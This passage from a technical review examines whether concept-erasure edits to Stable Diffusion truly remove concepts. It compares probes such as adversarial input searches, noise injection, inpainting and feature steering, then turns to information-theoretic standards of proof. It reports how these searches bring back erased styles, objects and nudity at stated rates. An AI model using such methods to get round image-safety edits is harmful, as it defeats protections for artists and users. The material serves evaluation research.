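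Removal and avoidance should also leave different pictures in the concept's place. Lu and colleagues made 25 images per concept at increasing strengths of each edit and measured how far their CLIP vectors moved from the original model's. Methods closer to removal tended to produce one consistent replacement, while methods closer to avoidance gave more varied pictures, similar to those the model makes with no prompt. The researchers warn that avoidance can sometimes produce a consistent replacement too.

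The substitution test can therefore misjudge whether a model has lost a concept. A model that drew the same castle for every "church" prompt would fail the test because it still responds to the word, even if no prompt could make it draw a church. A model that treated "church" as an empty prompt would pass, at least when the placeholder is also an empty prompt, even though it could still draw churches.

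### Seven methods, several probes

The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and thirteen concepts. Three were the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. The other ten were objects: English springer spaniel, airliner, garbage truck, parachute, cassette player, chainsaw, tench (a freshwater fish), French horn, golf ball and church.

Lu and colleagues compared seven erasure methods. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) is the least-squares edit to cross-attention described earlier, and RECE repeats a similar edit to catch vectors that could still bring the concept back. ESD-x fine-tunes the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u fine-tunes the denoising network more broadly. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the concept less likely. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for inputs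 that bring the concept back and trains the model against them.

The table gives the percentage of images in which an image classifier found the erased concept. The last column instead gives the classifier's success rate on concepts that the edit was supposed to leave alone. The unedited model scores about 78 percent on the erased concepts.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Input search A | Input search B | Finishing after 5 steps | Finishing after 10 steps | Added noise | Other concepts |
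|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |

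With ordinary prompts, every editing method looks successful. The two input searches are used to find an input, not necessarily made of real words, that gets the edited model to draw the concept. Search A raised the rate at which the UCE-edited model drew the concept from 4.4 to 71.2 percent, not far below the unedited model's rate, but it made no difference for the model edited with gradient ascent.

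The result can depend heavily on which search is used. On RECE, search A found the concept in 58.2 percent of images and search B in only 7.2 percent, so someone who ran only search B might have concluded that little of the concept was left. Search B found more than search A in the gradient ascent and Task Vector models. A low score on one search therefore shows only that this search, with its particular budget, found little.

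### Finishing another model's picture

In the completion probe, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps, and the edited model finishes the picture. When the original model ran five steps, the model edited with UCE produced the concept in 42.7 percent of images, and the one edited with gradient ascent did so in 1.1 percent. The model edited with STEREO never produced it from ordinary prompts, but did so in 3.2 percent of images after five steps and 21.2 percent after ten.

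A five-step start evidently doesn't force the network that finishes the picture to draw the concept. The gradient ascent model almost never completed the tested concepts, though it could still draw others about half the time.

UCE's high score is harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues ran UCE with the empty prompt as its target, so a perfect edit would finish each picture as the original model would with an empty prompt. That could still produce a church quite often, because the early steps settle much of the picture. The missing comparison is the original model finishing the same pictures with an empty prompt. If it also produced the concept about 43 percent of the time, UCE's score would be what a perfect edit should give, though the result would still count as avoidance.

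### Adding noise

Another probe adds extra random noise during generation, which might bring a concept back if the model was only steered away from it. The concept appeared in 30.7 percent of the ESD-x images and 21.9 percent of the UCE images, but in only 2.7 percent of the gradient ascent images. In some cases, the noise brought back a church after both input searches had failed.

These rates are not comparable with the ones for ordinary prompts, because each image was the best of 24, chosen by CLIP for its similarity to the concept. ESD-x drew the concept in 3.6 percent of ordinary images. If 24 ordinary images were independent, the chance that at least one showed the concept would be

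$$1-(1-0.036)^{24}\approx 0.59$$

which is well above 30.7 percent. The calculation is too simple, since the 3.6 percent may come mostly from a few prompts that fail often, and CLIP may not pick the right image. But it shows that the probe needs a comparison with the best of 24 ordinary images. Otherwise, nobody can tell how much of the result comes from the noise and how much from the number of tries.

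Standard samplers that add noise between steps also brought concepts back. With two of them, the classifier found the concept in about 17 to 18 percent of UCE images and about 20 to 21 percent of ESD-x images. If these rates come from single tries, an edit that looks complete under a deterministic sampler could fail noticeably when a user switches to another standard sampler.

Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that adding noise gives the concept a nonzero probability of appearing. The sketch assumes that the edited model retains some trace of the concept, which is what the test is meant to determine. Normally distributed noise also gives every possible latent at least a tiny probability in any model, so only how often the concept appears can be evidence that the model retains it.

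### Filling in a hole

For the inpainting probe, Lu and colleagues blanked out the middle of a picture of the concept and had each edited model fill it in. The classifier then recognised the concept in 62 to 69 percent of images, compared with 78 percent for the unedited model. At first sight, this suggests all seven methods left the concept almost untouched.

The evidence is weak because the classifier was given the whole image. The hole was 225 pixels square, about 19 percent of the 512-pixel-square picture. The rest still came from the original picture of a church or a garbage truck, and a classifier could often recognise either with a grey square in the middle. Scoring the same pictures with the hole left grey would show how much of the 62 to 69 percent came from the surroundings.

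The researchers also measured CLIP similarity between the concept and the filled-in patch alone. The unedited model scored 29.5 and the edited ones scored between 22.7 and 26.9. Whole pictures from ordinary prompts, nearly all without the concept, scored between 19.6 and 24.3. Scores for a patch and a whole picture aren't strictly comparable, but the overlap suggests that some of the filled-in patches contained little of the concept.

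Individual pictures can be more striking than the averages. The Task Vector model resisted both input searches fairly well, but it still filled in a recognisable version of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. This is some evidence the style survived, although a model could also extend swirls from the edges of the hole without having learned anything specific to Van Gogh.

### The cost to other concepts

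The methods that best resisted the probes also did the most damage to other concepts. Lu and colleagues measured this damage by generating images of the twelve concepts on their list that a given edit had not targeted. UCE scored 75.0 percent on these, close to the unedited model's 78 percent on the erased concepts. Gradient ascent scored 52.2 percent and STEREO scored 52.8 percent.

General damage might also lower the recovery rates, because a model that draws everything badly will draw the erased concept badly too, but it can't explain most of the effect. The gradient ascent model drew other concepts in about half of its images, while it drew the erased concept in at most 6.5 percent on any probe in the table.

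Erasing a concept may damage other concepts more than these scores show. An edit that erased "English springer" was tested on churches and chainsaws rather than other spaniels, and Bui and colleagues found that erasure does the most damage to closely related concepts.

Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance and that no single probe is sufficient. Their data support the second conclusion more firmly, because some of the high recovery rates lack a baseline. STEREO's jump from 3.2 to 21.2 percent on the completion probe also shows that the division into two mechanisms isn't clean. The study covers no verbs, relationships or abstract ideas. The researchers acknowledge that even the goal of erasure can be unclear, since someone who erases Van Gogh's style may or may not want to erase Edvard Munch's too.

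### Features that weaken after an edit

All the probes so far judge the edited model by its pictures. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, start from its activations, the numbers that the network computes in its intermediate layers. A single activation vector mixes information about many things, so they use a sparse autoencoder to separate it into parts. This is a small network that learns a long list of directions, called features, and rewrites each vector as a combination of only a few of them:

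$$h\approx b+\sum_i z_i\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, $z_i$ is how active it is, and $b$ is a constant. At most 32 features can be active at once. The researchers train the autoencoder only on the original model, then apply it to both models so they can compare the same features before and after the edit.

The comparison uses matched prompts that describe the same scene and differ in one word, such as "cat" and "dog". This is a substitution test inside the network with a sibling concept as the placeholder. For each feature, let $m_i$ be its average activity for "cat" minus its average activity for "dog" in the original model, $s_i$ the spread of that difference across prompts and seeds, and $m_i'$ the average difference in the edited model. Leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero, the score is

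$$V_i=\frac{|m_i|}{s_i}\,(1-R_i)$$

where $R_i$ is $m_i'/m_i$, limited to between 0 and 1. Suppose a feature has an average difference of 2.0 in the original model, a spread of 0.5, and an average difference of 0.4 in the edited model. Then $R_i=0.2$ and the score is $4\times0.8=3.2$. A feature that responded as strongly as before would score zero.

High-scoring features are those that distinguished cats from dogs before the edit and do so less afterwards. The model may still be able to draw a cat despite these weaker responses, so Shi and colleagues test whether it can. They take the original model's responses on 30 high-scoring features, turn them into a fixed direction, and add it to the edited model's activations, keeping the prompts and weights the same. As a control, they assign the same values to randomly chosen features.

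They tried this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six erasure methods and thirteen concepts: four objects, four painting styles, four copyrighted characters and logos, and nudity. They counted a concept as recovered if an automatic detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often with the chosen features than with the random ones, and the difference was significant in a paired statistical test. The test scenes differed from those used to find the direction.

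The table gives results for five of the concepts. Each cell shows the percentage of images in which the detector found the concept, first with the chosen features and then with random ones. A dash means too few cases qualified for testing.

| Concept | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | SPEED | MACE | SDErasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | – | 100 / 0 | 81 / 44 |
| Cat | 74 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 76 / 0 | 72 / 3 | 62 / 0 | 81 / 6 |
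| Seurat | 94 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 78 / 0 | – | 91 / 0 | 81 / 14 |
| Van Gogh | 12 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 15 / 0 | – | – | – |
| Monet | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Bicycles came back strongly for every method tested, while Monet's style never came back. Of the 78 combinations of concept and method, 67 had enough suitable cases to test, and 40 of those met the criterion for recovery, mostly for objects and nudity.

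The results at both extremes are hard to interpret. In the four cells where the detector found a bicycle in every image, repeated bicycle frames filled the pictures and displaced the person named in the prompt. The fifth bicycle result is unclear because random features alone brought back a bicycle in 44 percent of images. The Seurat results may partly reflect a general dotted technique, because the detector's output was sensitive to a competing label for pointillism.

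The zero results for Monet apply only to directions built from a few selected features. When Shi and colleagues instead added the whole average difference between the matched prompts, Monet's brushwork reappeared. So here too, a negative result from one probe is weak evidence that the concept has been removed.

### How far the audit's results hold up

Shi and colleagues describe the main set of results as exploratory. They chose which layers to alter in two ways, and the table shows the stronger result for each cell. Separately, the two methods produced 22 and 37 recoveries out of 67. Results on the test scenes also influenced some of the design.

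They therefore fixed the procedure and ran a fresh test on cats erased with UCE. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images with the chosen features and in none of 48 with random ones. If both kinds of feature worked equally well, all seven cats would appear with the chosen features less than 1 percent of the time. The effect is probably real, but the 15 percent detection rate is far below the 76 percent in the table and misses the study's 20-point criterion.

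Three people also judged a sample of images for the same concept and method. They recognised a cat in the scene the prompt described in 10 of 20 images with the chosen features and 1 of 20 with random features. A small trial with FLUX.1-schnell, a newer model, was less convincing. The detector found an English springer in 11 of 48 images with the chosen features and 8 of 48 with random ones.

Another control used a direction built for a different concept. Averaged over the 67 combinations, with one way of choosing layers, the right concept's direction succeeded in 40 percent of images, the wrong concept's in 4 percent and random features in 2 percent. So the result depends on what the direction contains, not just on disturbing the network. A noise-based probe limited to one image per case also succeeded only 4 percent of the time, which is another reason to suspect that repeated tries matter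 for such probes.

It is less clear that the edit hid the concept in the weakened features. In a comparison where UCE had erased cats, features chosen by another method's importance score brought back a cat in 21 of 48 images, while the weakened features did so in 8. When Shi and colleagues gave both models identical latents and prompts, features still weakened, but the list of the most affected ones changed, and the overlap they report works out to 8 of 30.

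The direction could also produce the concept when the prompt didn't mention it. Because the direction carries information from the original model, the edited model may be using information it kept or building the concept from what the researchers added. Shi and colleagues don't determine which is happening, or how much information about the concept remains after an edit.

### Finding the concept or supplying it

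Every probe raises the same question of whether it finds the concept in the model or supplies it. The completion probe supplies the first steps of a picture, and the inpainting probe supplies about four fifths of one. An input search may also supply a good deal. For example, other researchers developed search A to make models draw particular things shown in a user's pictures, including things absent from the training data.

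In the published version of their study, Lu and colleagues added a probe that steers generation with a small classifier trained to recognise the concept. It produced apparent traces of the concept in models where other probes had not, but these may come from the classifier, since one that recognises churches also contains information about what churches look like.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *TINA+* that unconstrained inversion, which searches for starting noise that reproduces a chosen picture, can succeed even on a randomly initialised model. A recognisable picture from such a probe is therefore no evidence that the model knew the concept.

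The low scores for gradient ascent, where search A found only 0.6 percent, suggest that the search doesn't supply concepts to every model. A negative control would mean running the probe on a model known to lack the concept. This result is only a rough substitute, because gradient ascent had also damaged the model's other abilities.

A fair negative control is a model that lacks the concept but is otherwise about as capable as the edited one. A random network lacks the concept, so if a probe succeeds on it, the concept came from the probe. If the probe fails, that is weaker evidence that the probe isn't supplying the concept, because a random network can't draw anything. A competent model that had never seen an okapi could still draw stripes, hooves and giraffes, and might combine them into an okapi given a few hints. The closest match to the edited model would be one trained in the same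 way without the concept.

The control also has to be tested in the same way as the edited model, with the same half-finished pictures or search material, number of tries, detector, and rule for choosing images. The unedited model should be tested too, to show that the probe can detect the concept when it is present. Suppose the probe finds okapis in 78 percent of images from the unedited model and 43 percent from the edited one. A control score of 2 percent would mean that the edited model has kept a strong response that the probe alone can't explain, while a score of 40 percent would mean that almost all of the apparent recovery comes from the probe.

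A direction taken from one model and added to another's activations may fail even if it carries plenty of information about okapis, because separately trained models don't usually use the same direction for the same thing. One solution is to start with a model that has never seen a certain invented animal and train a copy to draw it. Researchers can then add a direction from the copy to the original model, whose internal directions should still be similar. If the original model then draws the animal, the information came from the direction.

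## What it would take to show that nothing remains

Even a well-controlled probe tests only one way of reaching a concept, while Carter's standard for complete erasure requires that the model have no distinguishable representation of it at any point in generation. Whether a representation is distinguishable depends on who or what makes the comparison. A trained classifier may easily separate two sets of pictures that look the same to a person, and the network's activations may differ clearly in ways the classifier doesn't detect.

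A concept is completely erased if no procedure can use what the model computes, such as a picture, a latent or a set of activations, to guess better than chance whether the prompt contained the concept word or the placeholder. Experiments only show that particular procedures failed, so a claim of complete erasure needs either a proof or a limit on which procedures count.

### Information that only some readers can use

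Suppose someone intercepts an encrypted message. In the usual sense of information theory, the message contains everything in the original text, because unlimited computing power could recover it. In practice, the interceptor learns almost nothing. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to argue for measuring information relative to a class of readers. Let $C$ record which word was in the prompt, $h$ what the reader receives, and $\mathcal V$ the class of allowed readers. Each reader $f$ gives a probability to each word, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one:

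$$I_{\mathcal V}(h\to C)=\min_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f(C)\big]-\min_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f(C\mid h)\big]$$

The first term is the lowest average penalty a reader in $\mathcal V$ can achieve without seeing $h$, and the second is the lowest with it. If both words are equally common, the first term is 1 bit. If the best reader in $\mathcal V$ always gives the right word a probability of 0.8, the second term is 0.32 bits and the usable information is 0.68 bits. When $\mathcal V$ contains every possible reader, the measure equals ordinary mutual information, $I(C;h)$.

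Processing can increase usable information, as decryption does, even though it can't increase ordinary mutual information (a rule called the data-processing inequality). Each layer of an image generator processes the output of the one before, so a simple classifier might find no trace of an okapi in one layer's activations even though the next few layers turn those activations into stripes.

Limiting the class of readers makes the claim testable. Xu and colleagues prove that the error of an estimate from samples typically shrinks with the square root of the number of samples and grows with the complexity of the class. Ordinary mutual information, by contrast, is very hard to estimate for data with as many dimensions as a picture.

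### What linear erasure proves

The clearest guarantees concern linear readers, which compute weighted sums of their inputs. Most of this research involves editing text representations, for example to stop a classifier from using gender, but the mathematics applies to any vectors.

Suppose we collect activation vectors from many okapi prompts and many object prompts. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor does better than a constant guess if and only if the two groups have the same average vector. The proof that equal averages are sufficient is short. A linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output at the group's average vector. With a convex penalty, such as the logarithmic one above applied to a linear score, the average penalty for a group is at least the penalty for its average output. If the two groups share an average vector, they also share an average output,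 so always guessing that output does at least as well as the predictor.

The edit that follows from this is simple. After rescaling the data so that they vary equally in every direction, let $\mu$ be the overall average and $d$ the difference between the two group averages. The edit is

$$r(x)=x-\frac{d\,d^\top(x-\mu)}{\|d\|^2}$$

followed by undoing the rescaling. *LEACE* proves that, among edits consisting of a matrix multiplication and a shift, none with the same guarantee makes a smaller average squared change. The formula resembles Carter's collapsing edit. But Carter's version makes two individual vectors identical, while this one only equalises averages over many prompts.

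Two groups of vectors can have the same average and still be perfectly distinguishable. Suppose the edited okapi vectors are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), equally often, and the object vectors are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), equally often. Both groups average (0, 0), so the theorem applies, but multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for every okapi vector and −1 for every object vector. Even a linear rule, "okapi if the coordinates add up to more than 1", is right for three of the four vectors. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers convex penalties, because a count of wrong answers isn't convex. More generally, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear representation can hold a lot of information about something but little that a limited decoder can use.

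Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, use a similar layout to show how a later classifier can undo the protection. Their classifier computes a linear score for each quadrant of the plane, then picks the highest, which is a nonlinear step. The highest score identifies the quadrant, which reveals the concept. They also prove that a classifier with only two outputs can't leak the concept, under a restricted model of how it assigns probabilities. Cross-attention also puts linear scores through a softmax, so the generator might still respond differently to the two words even if the text vectors had equal averages.

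The averages also come from a finite sample. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds for the data used to fit the edit but does not automatically extend to new data. A new prompt, such as one about an okapi in a library, could still stand out.

*LEACE* gives a reasonable answer to some of this. Research on networks' internals suggests that they encode features in linear subspaces, so linear edits may be enough in practice. The paper's "concept scrubbing" procedure also repeats the edit at every layer, which removes information that the previous layer's processing has made linearly readable again. But this argument is about how networks usually work, and it doesn't extend the proof to nonlinear readers.

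Erased concepts are harder to hide from nonlinear classifiers than from linear ones. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) report that existing methods remain vulnerable to nonlinear classifiers. Their own method changes the representation gradually, so they can measure how much less useful the representation becomes with each gain in protection.

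*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) gives conditions that would be sufficient for complete protection. An encoder turns the original representation into $Z$, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original from $Z$ and the concept's label. If $Z$ is statistically independent of the concept, no method can recover the concept from it. If the decoder also rebuilds the original exactly, the encoder has lost no other information.

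The theorem describes a $Z$ that meets both conditions, but Simai and colleagues acknowledge that training on finite data may not produce one. They also assume that everything worth keeping is independent of the concept. In a simulation, small departures from this assumption caused only slight harm. The departure might be large for okapis, because pictures of them often show forest, so a representation that keeps the forest would still contain a clue to the animal.

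### Zero mutual information

Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, apply the all-readers standard to finished pictures. They set $C$ to 1 if the prompt contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and require the picture $X$ to have the same distribution either way:

$$p(X\mid C=1)=p(X\mid C=0),\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad I(C;X)=0$$

This is a substitution test in which all the neutral prompts together act as the placeholder. Pooling the prompts can hide differences. Suppose an edited model draws an empty beach for "an okapi in a forest" and an empty forest for "an okapi on a beach", while the neutral prompts "a forest" and "a beach" give the right scenes. With equal numbers of each prompt, the pooled okapi pictures match the pooled neutral pictures, even though each okapi prompt gives the wrong scene.

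Their method, SCORE, trains a discriminator to tell the two sets of pictures apart and trains the generator to fool it. They then state a limit on the remaining information in terms of $e^*$, the error rate of the best possible discriminator:

$$I(C;X)\le\log\frac{1}{1-2e^*}$$

This bound is wrong. When the best discriminator can only guess, $e^*$ is 0.5 and no information remains, but the bound is infinite. The proof relies on Fano's inequality, which gives an upper limit on how much uncertainty about $C$ remains after seeing the picture. This implies a lower limit on the information, but Fu and colleagues treat it as an upper limit.

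A correct bound is easy to derive when the two values of $C$ are equally common. For each picture, let $m$ be the probability of the less likely value. The best discriminator chooses the more likely one, so $e^*$ is the average of $m$. The uncertainty left by that picture is the binary entropy $H_b(m)$, which is at least $2m$ bits because the entropy curve is concave and meets the line $2m$ at 0 and ½. Averaging over pictures and combining the result with Fano's inequality gives

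$$1-H_b(e^*)\;\le\; I(C;X)\;\le\; 1-2e^*\quad\text{bits}$$

The upper limit, $1-2e^*$, is also the total variation distance between the two sets of pictures.

| Error rate of the best discriminator | Fu and colleagues' upper limit (bits) | Smallest possible information (bits) | Corrected upper limit (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 45% | 3.32 | 0.007 | 0.10 |
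| 50% | infinite | 0 | 0 |

At an error rate of 10 percent, the published limit is lower than the smallest amount of information that could remain.

Even the corrected bound requires the error rate of the best possible discriminator, $e^*$. Suppose a trained discriminator is wrong 45 percent of the time. At most 0.1 bits remain if no discriminator could do better, but the full bit remains if another could always be right. Fu and colleagues try to address this with a theorem stating that the trained discriminator's error on its sample is close to $e^*$. But the standard result they rely on only limits the difference between a discriminator's error on the sample and its error on new pictures, so it doesn't show that the trained discriminator is nearly as good as the best possible one.

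The trained discriminator is also a poor test because the generator was trained specifically to fool it. A fair test would train new discriminators after the edit.

In another lemma, they claim that if the information is zero, adversarial prompts can't bring the concept back, because the pictures still come from the same distribution. That doesn't follow, since a new prompt has its own distribution of pictures. The earlier word-swapping software is a counterexample, because it hides which word the user typed but can still produce an okapi from a description.

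Fu and colleagues' experiments support the method better than this lemma does. On a benchmark of adversarial rephrasings, SCORE reduced successful recoveries to 2.3 percent, compared with 18.5 and 25.7 percent for two other methods. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar paraphrases may still bring out traces of the concept.

With the word-swapping software, a proof can rule out every method of recovering the original word. Nothing after the swap receives that word, so by the data-processing inequality no amount of computation can recover it. The proof relies on how the system works, and no test of outputs could replace it. It applies only to the word and doesn't establish what the model's weights hold.

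### Matching a model that never learned the concept

Comparing the edited model with one trained without the concept is a way to check the weights too. George and colleagues call a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data the gold standard, but their method, TILDE, is designed to keep the edited model as close as possible to the original while rarely showing the concept. In the earlier example, 75 percent of the images this target produced for "okapi" showed horse-like animals, which reflects what the original model had learned about okapis. A model that had never learned the word might draw a landscape.

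Like Cho and colleagues, George and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on pictures without the target style instead of training their reference models from scratch, so there is the same risk that the starting model already knew the style. On Cho and colleagues' distance measure, TILDE's average distance from these references was 130, the lowest of 11 methods. Cho and colleagues had found distances below 2 between their own retrained models. The experiments differ in some details, but even the best edited model seems far from matching the references.

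The retrained-model standard can also conflict with Carter's. Cho and colleagues' retrained models produced images with a consistent brown and blue look for "Van Gogh", so the name probably wasn't equivalent to a neutral placeholder. An edited model that matched them exactly would then fail the substitution test.

Cho and colleagues found an even clearer contrast in language models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a benchmark of facts about fictitious people, then used five methods to remove some of the facts. When asked what one person's father did for a living, a model trained without those facts guessed plausible jobs, such as videographer or dermatologist. One edited model repeated the word "narratives", and another sometimes replied that its understanding didn't cover the subject. The edited models also gave the plausible guesses much lower probabilities than the models trained without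 the facts did.

Differences like these can reveal that someone has edited a model. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one can identify which concepts have been erased from an edited model.

### Building a zebra from parts

Suppose a developer trains a capable model on a dataset that contains no zebras but does contain horses, as well as black and white stripes on shirts and awnings. The word "zebra" may mean nothing to this model, but the prompt "a white horse covered in black stripes" might still produce a passable zebra.

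Suppose the retrained model produces a zebra from this description 30 percent of the time. An edited model with the same rate would match it on this prompt. A rate of 60 percent would suggest that the edited model had kept something about zebras. A rate of zero would mean that it had lost more than it needed to, perhaps because the edit had made it worse at drawing horses or stripes. Fu and colleagues argue that removing a concept must damage other concepts closely tied to it, though they give only a sketch of a proof.

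The developer also has to decide what "no zebras" means for a dataset, including whether to remove toy zebras, zebra-print sofas and captions that mention zebra crossings. Removing more of these makes it harder for the reference model to compose a zebra, but also makes the model worse at toys, sofas and streets. Some concepts are also harder to compose than others. A zebra is close to a horse with a pattern on it, while an okapi's head and proportions are harder to get right from a short description.

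The right standard depends on why someone wants the concept removed. If an artist wants to remove their paintings' influence from a model, the right comparison is a model trained without those paintings, even if it can produce something similar from a description. If the aim is to prevent a certain kind of picture from ever appearing, matching a model trained without such pictures isn't enough, because that model might still produce one from a description.

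### What the finished model can't show

A developer could claim to have retrained a model without the concept's pictures. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that nobody can verify such a claim from the finished weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, each based on an average over a small batch of examples, and different batches can have almost the same average. So if a step used a certain photograph, the developer may be able to find a batch without that photograph that would have had nearly the same effect.

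Replacing every such batch gives a plausible training record that never includes the photograph but produces the same model. If unlearning only means having weights that training without the photograph could have produced, the model has "unlearned" the photograph without changing. Thudi and colleagues show experimentally that such substitutions are possible for standard models and datasets, within a small error at each step. They conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, and that developers must provide evidence that they followed a suitable one.

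Some definitions of unlearning require the procedure to produce the same distribution of models as retraining would, and a forged record for one model doesn't establish that. But even under these definitions, an auditor can't verify unlearning by inspecting a single model, since the requirement applies to the whole distribution.

A better reply, at least for concept erasure, is that the argument concerns training examples, not abilities. The same weights may result from training with or without a certain photograph. But whether a model can draw a zebra depends only on its weights, its sampler and the inputs it accepts, so in principle an auditor could settle the question by trying every input. In practice there are too many to try, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives $10^{40}$ possible ten-word prompts, before counting random seeds or starting images.

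An audit of the training procedure could confirm that the developer used no zebra pictures, but the model might still be able to compose a zebra.

### A ladder of claims

Claims about erasure range from a negative result in one experiment to a statement about everything the model could ever produce.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The word has no measured effect on the pictures. | A substitution test that found no difference, reported with its prompts, placeholders, settings, features and sample size |
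| Any effect of the word is smaller than a stated amount. | An equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance, and a separate count of rare pictures |
| No reader in a stated class can tell the word from the placeholder. | New readers of that class, trained after the edit and tested on new prompts, at every denoising step and layer |
| No reader of any kind can tell them apart. | A proof, based on how the system works, that both words lead to the same distribution of pictures and internal states |
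| Other tested routes recover no more of the concept than they would from a model that never learned it. | Several kinds of probe, each also run on the unedited model and a comparable negative control |
| The model behaves like one that never learned the concept. | Several models trained from scratch without it, compared over a wide range of prompts, with the edited model as close to them as they are to one another |
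| The model can't produce the concept at all. | A proof that covers every possible input |

The first four claims are about the word, and the last three are about what the model can do without it. The word-swapping software and the retrained models' response to "Van Gogh" show that neither kind of claim implies the other, so a developer who wants the word to be neutral and the model to lack the concept needs evidence for both.

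An auditable training record would support the claim that the model never learned the concept, but not that the model can't produce it. A model trained without any images of zebras might still be able to produce a picture of one.
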